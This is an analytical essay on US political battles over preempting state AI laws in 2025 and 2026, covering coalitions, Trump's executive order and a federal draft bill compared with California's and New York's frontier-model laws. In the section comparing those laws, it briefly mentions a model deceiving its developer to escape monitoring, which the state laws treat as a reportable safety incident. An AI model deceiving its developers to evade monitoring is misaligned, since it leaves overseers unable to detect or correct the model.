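### Hashim's bet

Hashim bet that the moratorium would have passed if it had covered only laws aimed at extreme risks, like SB 1047. TechNet, the industry's trade group, had asked for something close to that early in 2025.

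He was probably right, though the vote could have been close. A narrow moratorium would not have affected the ELVIS Act, so Blackburn would have had little reason to fight it. The governors would have kept their laws on explicit images and copyright. Hawley, who had once proposed licences for advanced AI, would probably still have voted to strike the moratorium, and so would Rand Paul and Ron Johnson if their concern for states' rights extended to laws they might dislike. Those three and all 47 Democrats would have made 50 votes, one short of a majority.

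The opponents would then have needed the vote of Collins, Moran or Murkowski, without help from the musicians, parents and attorneys general who had made the broad version unpopular. They would also have needed every Democrat, but eight Democratic members of Congress had written to Newsom to oppose SB 1047.

Even if Hashim would have won his bet, that would show only that frontier-model laws had few defenders in the Senate, not that anyone would have suffered for defending them. No state had yet enacted such a law, so senators may never have heard from a constituent who wanted one. A draft bill in 2026 came closest to testing the bet.

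### Winning without a shared motive

Hashim, Mowshowitz and Thierer all explained why people opposed the moratorium, and they are mostly right about that, but a coalition doesn't need a shared motive. A landowner who wants to keep his view and a group worried about the climate can stop the same pipeline. We would call the environmentalists toxic in that county if the landowner's neighbours had shunned him for associating with them, but not just because the neighbours cared more about the view.

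The moratorium fight weakens the claim that association with AI safety groups taints a coalition. Child-safety groups, unions and state legislators worked with AI safety advocates under their own names, and the campaign won.

Concern about catastrophic risk also played some part. Mowshowitz himself presumed that it had a large influence in the background. Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation did much of the organizing, and some of their largest donors support them because of catastrophic risk. Those donors therefore helped pay for a campaign about children and musicians. Their support is not evidence that their position is popular, because the public never saw that position.

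The skeptics have a stronger case about what such a coalition can do next. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, said that it was easy for everyone to agree on "what we don't want" and harder to say what they did want. Mowshowitz concluded from this that opponents of a terrible bill can reasonably point to all of its problems, including ones they don't care much about, but people trying to pass a good bill have to explain what it is really for. If he is right, the safety advocates chose their arguments sensibly in June 2025 but could not use the same approach to pass a frontier-model law. Hashim likewise expected them to succeed when their interests matched those of more powerful groups, and to struggle otherwise.

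### The "doomer" label in 2025

The moratorium's supporters mostly did not attack the "AI safety" label or the funding behind it, though they would have had good reason to if either had been a weak point.

David Sacks came closest when he warned Republicans about "Effective Altruist" billionaires. But he was complaining about a claim about AI and job losses that Barack Obama had shared, and did not mention the moratorium's opponents. Around the same time, Sacks and his co-hosts attacked "doomers" at length on the All-In podcast. According to Mowshowitz, they then discussed the budget bill without mentioning the moratorium.

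Cruz called his opponents left-wing, although they included seventeen Republican governors. In late June he said that SB 1047 was "so left wing" that even Newsom wouldn't sign it, and that Colorado's law would turn AI into "the left's DEI police", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. On the Senate floor he predicted that "radical left-wing groups" would be pleased with the result.

Industry groups limited their arguments to policy. The statements that Cruz's staff collected in the Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI* are about start-ups, China and a patchwork of state laws. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) quotes the American Edge Project and the Consumer Technology Association complaining about the same patchwork after the defeat.

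No partner is known to have left the coalition in 2025 because of the safety groups' views or donors. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because hardly anyone tried to drive partners out. The moratorium's supporters may have thought the label wouldn't work, or they may have seen no need for it, since they expected to win until Monday night. The label would have been hard to apply to Sarah Huckabee Sanders or the Teamsters in any case. If an organization declined to sign a letter because Encode had signed it, we would probably never hear about it.

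The attacks became much more direct in the autumn. In October, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark published an essay arguing that too many people were pretending AI could not threaten humanity. Sacks accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was frightening people to get rules in its favour. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) reported that the fight was as much about state laws as federal ones. In November, Sacks made his charge about a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

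The populists do not seem to have backed away. In December, hard-right podcasters who rarely criticized Trump were mobilizing against Sacks over preemption, according to a Verge article republished by the Institute for Family Studies. The Future of Life Institute, one of the best-known safety groups, also brought church leaders, conservative academics, union officials and progressive organizations together in New Orleans. In March 2026 it released the resulting declaration of shared principles on AI, according to another Verge article republished by the Institute for Family Studies. The participants' attendance suggests that they did not expect association with the safety group to damage their reputations.

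### The White House and Anthropic

Anthropic lost goodwill in the White House by opposing the moratorium. On 30 May, Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* that the company's lobbying had angered White House staff working on AI, who had come to see it as an obstacle. Officials had complained about Anthropic by name at a recent meeting, he reported.

The Trump administration had other complaints about Anthropic, so it is hard to say how much of the dispute was about AI safety. Anthropic had hired former Biden officials, and one of its advisers had opposed the administration's plan to send AI chips to the Gulf states. Amodei had also predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. A company with no interest in catastrophic risk could have annoyed the administration in the same ways.

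Still, the company evidently wanted to repair the damage. In December, Amodei met administration officials and a bipartisan group of senators to improve relations, Semafor reported, and his company stressed that it agreed with Trump about winning the AI race. A company that takes a safety-minded position in public can therefore lose access to this White House. By contrast, senators who opposed the moratorium in June, such as Hawley, faced an angry industry but had a large conservative audience on their side.

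### Whether the partners took up catastrophic risk

Joe Allen, who covered AI for Bannon's *War Room*, shows how someone can work with safety advocates without sharing their main belief. His objection is religious, and he told Woolf that trying to create something greater than the human mind was "among the most blasphemous endeavors" a person could undertake. He told Transformer that he was never convinced AI would lead to collective ruin, but found the doomers' warnings compelling enough to build a movement on, even if they were exaggerated.

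Allen says he began talking in the summer of 2025 to the leaders of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, about starting such a movement. The result was Humans First, which launched in March 2026 with a left wing and a right wing. The center lent it money to get started. Amy Kremer, a Tea Party activist who had helped organize the rally before the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, led the right wing. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI had recommended her.

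Critics on the right soon attacked the origins of Humans First. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* called it a fake grassroots movement that "AI doomsayers" had built to infiltrate the right. In April, the group became a purely conservative organization under Kremer, and its left wing began to split off. Kremer attributes the split to left and right organizing differently, but in Transformer's assessment the criticism played a significant part. Allen, who wanted a nonpartisan movement, quit over the split.

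This is the story's best evidence for the messenger claim. Complaints about effective altruist money apparently helped cause a bipartisan group to break up and lose one of its founders. The complaints had some basis. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that the group had taken no money from Dustin Moskovitz. But Open Philanthropy, which he funds, had given the Center for AI Safety more than $10.5 million by early 2024, and Humans First had not repaid its loan from the center by August 2026.

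But the group continued to push for AI safety after the split. On 18 May 2026 it published a letter in which more than 60 of Trump's allies, including Bannon, asked the president to require testing and government approval of the most powerful models before their release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes the letter's warning about systems that could help in "designing bioweapons, breaking into critical infrastructure, or manipulating financial markets". The signers wanted the government to treat such systems as seriously as nuclear technology and aviation.

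The signers were asking for more than SB 1047 would have required. That bill would not have required developers to get government approval before releasing a model. Less than two years after Newsom vetoed it, Bannon told Axios that "we must have mandatory testing and government approval".

Safety advocates were involved in the letter, so it doesn't show that populists arrived at the argument by themselves. Steinhauser and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute both signed, along with Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies and dozens of pastors and local activists, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*. For the question of toxicity, though, who was willing to sign the letter matters more than who drafted it. Bannon and the pastors signed an argument about catastrophic risk alongside two professional safety advocates,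 and addressed it to a president whose advisers opposed the policy.

The depth of this concern is less clear. The dangers that The Decoder lists, which also include election interference and threats to the military, mostly involve people misusing AI. Loss of human control, the fear most associated with "doomers", isn't on the list. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that stories about chatbots manipulating children had led her to get involved. By the summer, Humans First was putting much of its energy into protests against data centers, and none of the protesters Transformer interviewed in New Jersey knew much about the group beyond its name. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists working on AI safety, which found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI.

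The letter didn't win the policy that week either. Trump had been about to sign a weaker order, under which companies could volunteer their models for government testing up to 90 days before release. On 21 May, three days after the letter, he postponed it indefinitely. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had lobbied him against it. Sacks reportedly argued that voluntary testing would work like a licensing system and that a later president could make it compulsory. Trump said that he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. In Kahn's account, neither Sacks nor Trump objected that effective altruists were behind the idea.

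## The defense bill attempt and the executive order of December 2025

Supporters of preemption tried again less than five months after the 99-1 vote. On 17 November 2025, House majority leader Steve Scalise said that Republican leaders wanted to block state AI laws through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defense policy bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Congress passes that bill every year, so members often attach unrelated measures to it. President Trump, who had stayed publicly silent in June, endorsed the plan the next evening, writing on Truth Social, "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill".

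### A fight over an unpublished text

The House and Senate had each passed a defense bill without preemption, and Scalise never published the wording he wanted to add. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that nobody outside the talks knew how broad the measure was or how long it would last (MacKenzie, *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*). Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) cited people familiar with the talks, who said the drive was meant to stop new rules in New York and California. But the news aggregator Particle.news summarized reports that negotiators were considering a narrower text that spared laws on child safety and transparency (*AI Rulemaking Power Struggle Intensifies*). Such a text might have left California's SB 53 in place, because that law mainly requires disclosure and reporting by developers.

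A close reading of one clause had helped break up the Blackburn-Cruz deal in June. Opponents had no text to examine in November, so they objected to preemption itself and to using a defense bill to pass it. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called it "a poison pill". Even Ted Cruz sounded unsure. "The president is pressing forward," he told reporters, according to Government Technology. "We'll see what happens."

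On 2 December, Scalise gave up on putting preemption in the defense bill. He told reporters that the bill "wasn't the best place" for it but that leaders were "still looking at other places", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

Trump's silence may have hurt the moratorium in June, but this second defeat rules that out as the full explanation of the first, because in November he asked for preemption by name and still didn't get it. The second defeat is weaker evidence about Republicans, because the defense bill needed Democratic votes to clear the Senate's usual 60-vote threshold, and most Democrats opposed preemption. *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress* (Everett, 2025) reported that congressional leaders would not let an argument about AI sink the defense bill. Democratic resistance may have been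 enough to stop preemption, and since nobody voted on it, we can't count the Republicans who would have opposed it too.

### Who came back

Most of those who opposed the moratorium in June also opposed the attempt to block state AI laws through the defense bill. In a column for UnHerd (2025), Michael Lind listed Steve Bannon, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Sarah Huckabee Sanders, along with Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Gavin Newsom of California. Newsom had signed SB 53 since the Senate vote, so he now had his own frontier-model law to defend. Thirty-six state attorneys general wrote to Congress, compared with forty in May, according to Particle.news' *Bid to Block State AI Laws Escalates With NDAA Push*. After preemption was dropped from the bill, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said that the industry had "activated a movement that clapped back" (MLex's *US AI policy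 group celebrates state AI law preemption dropping from NDAA* (2025)).

The left was better organized than in June. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), a group of left-wing House Democrats, voted by a supermajority to oppose any preemption in the defense bill. Transformer also counted Senator Bernie Sanders in the coalition and named AI safety advocates as one of its main parts. Neither Lind nor Transformer mentioned Marsha Blackburn, the musicians or Anthropic, all prominent in June. But both lists are short, so the omissions don't show that any of them had dropped out.

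The opponents still said very little about catastrophic risk. The Progressive Caucus wrote about facial recognition, deepfakes, and chatbots that had encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. A 3 December letter from the Office of Rep. Ross (2025) addressed the harassment and abuse of women and girls. Matsui (2025), in a letter from House members, warned of bias and risks to children online. Opponents discussed chatbots more than they had in June and musicians less, but they mentioned frontier models just as rarely.

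### Whether preemption without federal rules was dead

Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* concluded that "preempting state laws without a meaningful federal substitute is dead in the water". As evidence, it cited Nathan Leamer, who had just endorsed a federal framework that, in Transformer's judgment, people would have considered far too expansive six months earlier. Leamer runs an organization financed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Transformer also thought that the defeat had made Trump look weak, and that he would be wary of future advice from Leamer and his allies.

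Despite his earlier wariness, Trump announced a "ONE RULE" executive order against state AI laws the following week and signed it on 11 December.

The main claim has held up better. A year later no preemption measure had become a statute, and the leading bill in Congress paired preemption with federal rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But the word "meaningful" matters, because supporters of preemption could promise federal rules without writing any. Trump's November post had already demanded "one Federal Standard" while his allies were circulating a block on state laws. Two defeats had forced supporters to accept that they needed to offer something, but the proposal the White House sent Congress in March 2026 was four pages long and closer to a list of priorities than a plan, according to Axios' *Trump's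 missed AI deadlines* (2026).

### What the order says

An executive order instructs federal agencies. It can't repeal a state law or forbid a state from passing one, as Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn points out in *Well, At Least the Anti-States' Rights AI EO Spares AI-CSAM Laws* (2025). So Trump's order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), relies on lawsuits, federal money and agency rulings.

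The executive order gave the attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The order suggests arguing that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations already preempt the law. Transformer traced the commerce argument to an idea Andreessen Horowitz published in September.

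The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The list had to include laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The second category could cover frontier-model laws, since they mostly require developers to publish and report information.

States on the list would then lose access to "non-deployment" funds from BEAD, the broadband program that Cruz had used in June. These funds are the money left over once a state has paid for its planned internet connections. They totaled about $20 billion nationally, forty times the $500 million that Cruz had attached to the moratorium. The order also required other agencies to consider making their grants conditional on a state's agreement not to enforce its AI laws.

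The order also required the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when federal law against deceptive business practices overrides state laws on AI outputs. The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure rule for AI models that would preempt conflicting state rules. David Sacks and Michael Kratsios had to write the proposal for Congress.

An earlier draft of the order was more hostile to AI safety. According to the text Transformer published, the 19 November draft described SB 53 as "premised on the purely speculative suspicion that AI might 'pose catastrophic risk'". It blamed such laws on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy", close to what Sacks had said about Anthropic a month earlier. The order Trump signed contains neither passage. The only state law it names is Colorado's, which it claims pushes AI models to give false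 answers to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

That edit is weak evidence that AI safety was not a political liability. The White House kept a law about bias as its example of a bad state law and dropped SB 53, which is about catastrophic risk. If officials had thought that ridiculing fear of AI would win over the public, or the Republicans who had just helped to defeat them, they would probably have kept both examples. But lawyers may have cut the passage because it could be quoted against the government in court, and the order still threatened SB 53 without naming it.

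### Why it spared child safety

The order says the proposal to Congress must not preempt state laws on four subjects: child safety, data centers and computing infrastructure, state governments' purchase and use of AI, and "other topics as shall be determined". The November draft had no such list.

Child-safety groups got more from the order than any other part of the coalition. Child safety comes first on its list of exemptions, and the introduction also says that a national framework should protect children. At the signing, Sacks said "kids safety, we're going to protect", according to Hendrix (2025), in *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*. Artists did worse, since the introduction calls for respect for copyright but the list leaves out voices and likenesses, which Cruz had been willing to exempt in June. The order singled out for criticism the kind of law civil rights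 groups most wanted. Safety advocates got no exemption for frontier-model laws.

The populists had less influence than their part in the two victories might suggest. They took two drafts of their own to the White House in the week of the signing but failed to change the order, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025). Bannon complained that Sacks had "face-planted twice" in Congress and was now misleading the president. A column in Deseret News (2026) calls the child-safety exemption a compromise with Trump voters who had objected to the policy. If that is right, the populists' audience won a concession on child safety, but its leaders could not extend it to other issues.

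Pfefferkorn argues that hardly any politician can risk opposing child safety, because critics will accuse them of siding with abusers. She adds that dozens of states have laws against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and the federal government does not have the staff to sue them all. Frontier-model laws had neither advantage, because only a couple of states had them or were about to, and few voters had heard of them.

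So the list shows that safety advocates had little leverage of their own, but not that they were a political liability. The administration could have left frontier-model laws off without thinking they were unpopular. They were among the laws the industry most wanted to remove, and leaving them unprotected carried little political risk if the parents' groups were satisfied. Omitting them was also a sensible way to split the coalition.

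### How much the exemption was worth

As written, the exemption covers only the proposal to Congress. Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* notes that the order does not bar the attorney general or federal agencies from acting against child-safety laws. Pfefferkorn expected that, in practice, officials would apply the exemption to the rest of the order too.

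A Utah bill soon tested that expectation. Doug Fiefia, a Republican critic of the 2025 moratorium, sponsored HB 286, which combined child safety with the safety advocates' agenda. It would have required frontier developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, it would also have protected whistleblowers and made companies explain how they were reducing cybersecurity threats. On 12 February 2026 the White House sent Utah a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which called the bill "unfixable" and gave no explanation beyond a reference to "the Administration's AI Agenda". The bill died without a vote.

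The Deseret News column accused the White House of breaking its word, which is fair given what Sacks had said at the signing, but less so given the text of the order. Putting the frontier and child-safety provisions in one bill did not protect it, and since the memo gave no reasons, we don't know whether officials objected to one set of provisions or both.

More than 50 Republican state legislators from 22 states then wrote to Trump and cited the order's exemptions, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). Unlike the letter that 260 legislators sent in June 2025, this one prominently raised the danger from AI developers. It defended legislation "aimed at mitigating risks at leading AI labs" as well as protecting young people, as quoted in Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). Because these Republicans were telling a president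 of their own party that states should be free to regulate frontier companies, the letter is better evidence against the claim that this position is a liability than anything in the defense bill fight. However, "risks at leading AI labs" could mean several things.

Another test came in August, over a Minnesota law that bans "nudify" tools, which use AI to make fake nude pictures of real people. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to overturn the law, and the Justice Department filed in support of xAI (Constantin (2026), *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). Pfefferkorn's forecast was not exactly wrong, because she had mostly been discussing laws that punish the people who make such images, not the companies that supply the tools. But laws against explicit deepfakes had been among the opponents' favourite examples in 2025, and the administration was now helping a company fight one.

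### Lawsuits and money

Federal agencies were slow to carry out the rest of the order. Axios found that they had missed three of its main deadlines, all on 11 March 2026. Broadband Breakfast describes the later steps, and Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) covers the grant money.

| Instruction | Deadline | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge state laws in court | None for lawsuits | The Justice Department joined xAI's case against Colorado in April 2026 and supported its case against Minnesota in August |
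| Commerce Department's list of "onerous" laws | 11 March 2026 | Nothing published by 24 April |
| Conditions on broadband money | 11 March 2026 | "No final decision" by 30 June |
| FTC statement on AI outputs | 11 March 2026 | The FTC proposed a text on 1 July and asked for comments |
| National disclosure rule | 90 days to begin, counted from the Commerce list | Depends on the list |
| Proposal to Congress | None | Released on 20 March 2026 |

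The administration's closest thing to a court success is in Colorado. xAI sued over the state's AI law on 9 April, and two weeks later the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case. Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI for the time being. On 14 May, before any judge had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement based mainly on giving people notice. The litigation probably added to the pressure for a new law, but it wasn't the only cause, since efforts to amend and delay the old one were already under way (Proskauer, 2026). As Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, the FTC's July proposal was still aimed at the version Colorado had repealed.

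The Colorado case also does little to help the administration challenge frontier-model laws. The Justice Department argued that Colorado violated the Equal Protection Clause by requiring companies to prevent unintended racial and sexual disparities while permitting discrimination that promotes diversity. That argument would not work against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which are about catastrophes. According to S&P Global, two members of Congress, Evans and Langworthy, urged action against the RAISE Act because it made New York a "de facto national regulator". Neither case in the table concerns a frontier-model law.

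The status of the broadband money remained uncertain. Arielle Roth, who runs the federal agency in charge of it, told a House hearing in June that she would not "prejudge" whether states with AI laws would lose their share. In September the agency opened some of the remaining $21 billion to bids for homes that earlier rounds had missed, and said more guidance was not coming right away (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). At the end of that month, senators from both parties, including the Republicans Bill Cassidy and Susan Collins, were asking the administration for answers about the funds (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds*).

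### Which states slowed down

The threat had an effect even though no state is known to have lost money. In Virginia, Democrats shelved or killed more than a dozen AI bills in early 2026, partly because they feared losing broadband grants, according to Pluribus News' *AI legislation falters as White House applies pressure*. In Florida, the state Senate passed an "AI Bill of Rights" that DeSantis wanted, but Republican House Speaker Daniel Perez refused to take it up and said he shared the White House's view.

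Most states did not slow their AI legislation after the order. In June 2026, AP reported that legislators had introduced more AI bills than in the year before, and that Republicans were among the sponsors (ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026)). The bills were narrower than earlier ones, with more about chatbots and fewer about bias, but frontier-model laws were spreading. Illinois legislators voted almost unanimously for a bill that followed California and New York in requiring developers to guard against catastrophes such as biological attacks. The bill added a requirement for an independent audit. Its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed the order, saying of Illinois, "we're pretty independent."

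States were also enforcing existing laws. On 14 October, eight attorneys general sued OpenAI for marketing ChatGPT as safe (Zweifel-Keegan, *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*, 2026). They relied on ordinary laws against deceptive business practices, which even the House moratorium would probably not have blocked. In November, New York's attorney general created a unit to enforce the state's AI laws (StateScoop, *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement*, 2026).

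Brad Carson attributed the failure of AI bills in Republican states to people who "occupy a choke point", such as a governor or a speaker, whom the White House can intimidate one at a time (Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026)). His explanation fits Florida well and also describes the coalition's limits. Trump turned to an executive order because he could not get preemption through Congress, where his allies needed a majority and opponents could make members answer for their votes. Those opponents had no vote to win when Trump signed the order, his staff wrote to Utah, or Perez kept a bill off the floor. But an order is weaker than a statute, so states willing to ignore the White House could keep their laws.

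Democrats ran most of those states, so by discouraging Republican legislators from passing safety bills of their own, the order risked strengthening the association with Democrats that Leicht had warned about. Some Republicans were already reluctant. Giovanni Capriglione, the Republican sponsor of Texas's AI law, told Bloomberg Government that it was better to ban specific abuses than to regulate "what AI could theoretically do". Fiefia, by contrast, expected to try again in 2027, perhaps with a stronger bill.

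## The 2026 offers of federal rules in exchange for preemption

Trump's executive order could discourage states from passing AI laws, but only Congress could cancel the laws they already had. In June 2026 supporters of preemption made two new offers. On 4 June Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would have replaced state laws on the development of AI models with federal ones. Four days later Axios reported that the White House was offering to support bills on children's online safety if Congress overrode some state AI laws.

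The White House was trying to win over the parents' groups that had helped defeat the moratorium, while Obernolte was offering something to people worried about frontier models. If the two groups had shared only an opponent, each offer should have drawn one of them away from the other.

### The White House's trade

Marsha Blackburn, who had walked away from Cruz's compromise a year earlier, led the talks for the Senate. By her office's account, she wanted three things:

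- **The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA).** The Senate's version would impose a "duty of care", meaning that platforms must take reasonable steps against harms from design features such as endless scrolling.
- **The NO FAKES Act.** This would let people sue over AI copies of their voice or likeness that they had not authorized, as Tennessee's ELVIS Act already does for recording artists.
- **Age verification.** Mitchell (2026), in *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids from Online Threats*, names the App Store Accountability Act, which would make app stores check how old their users are.

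It was less clear what Blackburn would give up. Her spokesperson told Axios that the package was not "blanket pre-emption of all laws regulating AI or child safety". Her office also used the phrase "subject-matter" preemption, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. That suggests a list of topics on which states could no longer legislate, but by mid-June Blackburn had not introduced a text, so nobody outside the talks could check whether the list included frontier models. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) gave the length of the freeze as three years, but the Axios report it summarized had used that figure only for the Obernolte-Trahan draft.

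Blackburn's role in the talks fit her 2025 demand that federal protections come first. The Senate passed KOSA in July 2024, according to Tech Policy Press, but it died in the House because Republican leaders there opposed it, and White House pressure might have changed their minds. She also had a more personal reason to want a deal. She was running for governor of Tennessee against another member of Congress, and Trump had not yet chosen between them, as Zweifel-Keegan points out in *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption*.

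Her list supports the skeptics' account of why she turned against the moratorium. Once the White House offered federal protections for children and musicians, she was ready to bargain over the rest of state AI law. None of the three bills addressed catastrophic risk. She also left out the complaint about censorship of conservatives that she had taken up in the last hours of the 2025 fight, an omission Zweifel-Keegan noticed.

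### Who was tempted

The White House invited several conservative groups to discuss the idea, including the American Principles Project and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. It met separately with technology companies, reportedly Apple, Meta, Google and xAI. The conservative groups attended, and some thought the White House was receptive. They asked for the package to include federal rules on children's use of chatbots. But they feared that the White House's version of preemption would override most state laws on children and technology, which they would accept only if strong federal rules on the same subjects replaced them.

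One conservative leader with doubts about the deal told Mitchell that it was the White House's "last shot" at winning over part of the populist revolt against Big Tech. In 2025, White House advisers had mostly tried to beat the populists, so if the White House also saw the deal this way, it had learned from its two defeats.

By 24 June the talks were in trouble. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported that children's groups were uncomfortable with preempting state laws, and that factions in the White House disagreed about how much to preempt. House Republicans had meanwhile produced their own package, the KIDS Act, whose version of KOSA had no duty of care. Blackburn said that without one, the companies would go on "putting profit before the safety of our children".

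Richard Blumenthal, KOSA's main Democratic sponsor, rejected the exchange. "Preemption should not be a part of it, period," he said, as quoted in Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). A group of attorneys general opposed the House's KIDS Act and supported the Senate's KOSA, partly because KOSA let states enforce stronger protections. One of them, Tennessee's Jonathan Skrmetti, said the House bill would "hand Big Tech a shield". He was not commenting on Blackburn's deal, but it is awkward for a senator to trade away state powers that her own state's attorney general is asking Congress to protect.

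Some supporters of preemption also disliked the terms. The James Madison Institute thought state AI rules were onerous, but it called preemption on these terms "a Pyrrhic victory" because it believed that KOSA and age checks would restrict online speech. It advised the administration to reject the deal.

Congress also had another way to pass child-safety measures, which made the trade look less necessary. Chuck Grassley and Dick Durbin, the leading Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, filed two bills as amendments to the annual defense bill, without offering the industry anything in return. One was aimed at explicit deepfakes, and the other would let victims sue companies that host child sexual abuse material. House leaders had tried in 2025 to use the previous defense bill to block state AI laws.

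By December 2026 Congress had not enacted the White House's proposed trade. The children's groups had not split from the safety advocates over it, but this is weaker evidence of their loyalty than it seems, because they held back to keep their own state laws, as they had in 2025. An offer of KOSA in exchange for preempting only frontier-model laws would have been a harder test. The children's groups would then have gained a federal law they had wanted for years and given up only laws that mattered to others.

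### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Obernolte and Trahan's draft mainly targeted those laws. California's SB 53 is Scott Wiener's successor to SB 1047. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing the earlier bill, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and its duties begin on 1 January 2027. Illinois legislators passed a third such law in May 2026.

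Both laws cover models whose training took more than 10^26 computational operations, and most of the duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they would recognize and respond to a catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must report publicly on its intended uses and the risks they assessed. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model or a dangerous loss of control. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers. Neither law lets the state forbid a release.

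The draft, which its sponsors named the Great American AI Act, copied much of this. The table follows the comparison in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | Great American AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Published safety framework** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Report on each new frontier model** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
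| **Independent audits** | No | No | Within a year, then every six months, by auditors with a federal licence |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeated violation | $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately |

The audits were the draft's main addition. Auditors would have checked whether a developer was following its framework and whether the framework was good enough. SB 53 has nothing comparable. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) gives the example of xAI, which complies with the California law by publishing a cursory, general document. California has no realistic way to demand a better one. The draft would have let the Commerce Department set minimum standards for these documents. It would also have authorized $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the AI Safety Institute), which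 had a budget of $15 million.

In a few places the federal rules would have been weaker than the state laws. New York would have lost its 72-hour deadline. The state laws' definition of a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, but the draft's definition left this out. The draft protected whistleblowers only if they reported a violation of federal law, so an engineer who warned the government about a dangerous but legal experiment would have had no protection under it. Trahan's office told Bullock's side that it might fix the whistleblower provision.

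### What the draft would have frozen

The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It defined development as what a developer does to a model before deploying it, including training, fine-tuning, and deciding whether it meets the safety thresholds for release. States would have kept their laws on what happens after deployment, their common law, and general laws that don't single out AI.

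California's SB 53 requires a company to have a published framework for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. The draft's definition of development includes that decision, so California could no longer have enforced the requirement. SB 53 also requires the company to report the theft of a model. If the theft happened after release, California could have argued that the duty concerns events after deployment and therefore survives. The draft would have had a similar effect on the RAISE Act, though that law also requires developers to file ownership information with the state, which hardly regulates development.

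The sponsors evidently did not expect courts to divide the laws like this. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, listed SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as laws the draft would "federalize". State attorneys general could still have enforced the federal versions. The only laws the document listed as preempted were California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of California's SB 942, on watermarks for AI-generated content. But the bill's text did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If Congress had passed the draft in the summer of 2026, New York would have lost the RAISE Act before any company had to obey it.

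It was harder to tell how many other laws would be preempted. Bullock, who had found the flaw in the Blackburn-Cruz compromise a year earlier, thought quite a few would be. No federal statute had used the words "specifically regulating" before, so courts would have had to work out what they meant. Bullock expected them to look at what a state law does and not only at how the legislature phrased it. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court had reviewed a California ban on selling certain pork. Federal law did not let states regulate how slaughterhouses operate, and the Court struck down the ban because it "functions as a command to slaughterhouses."

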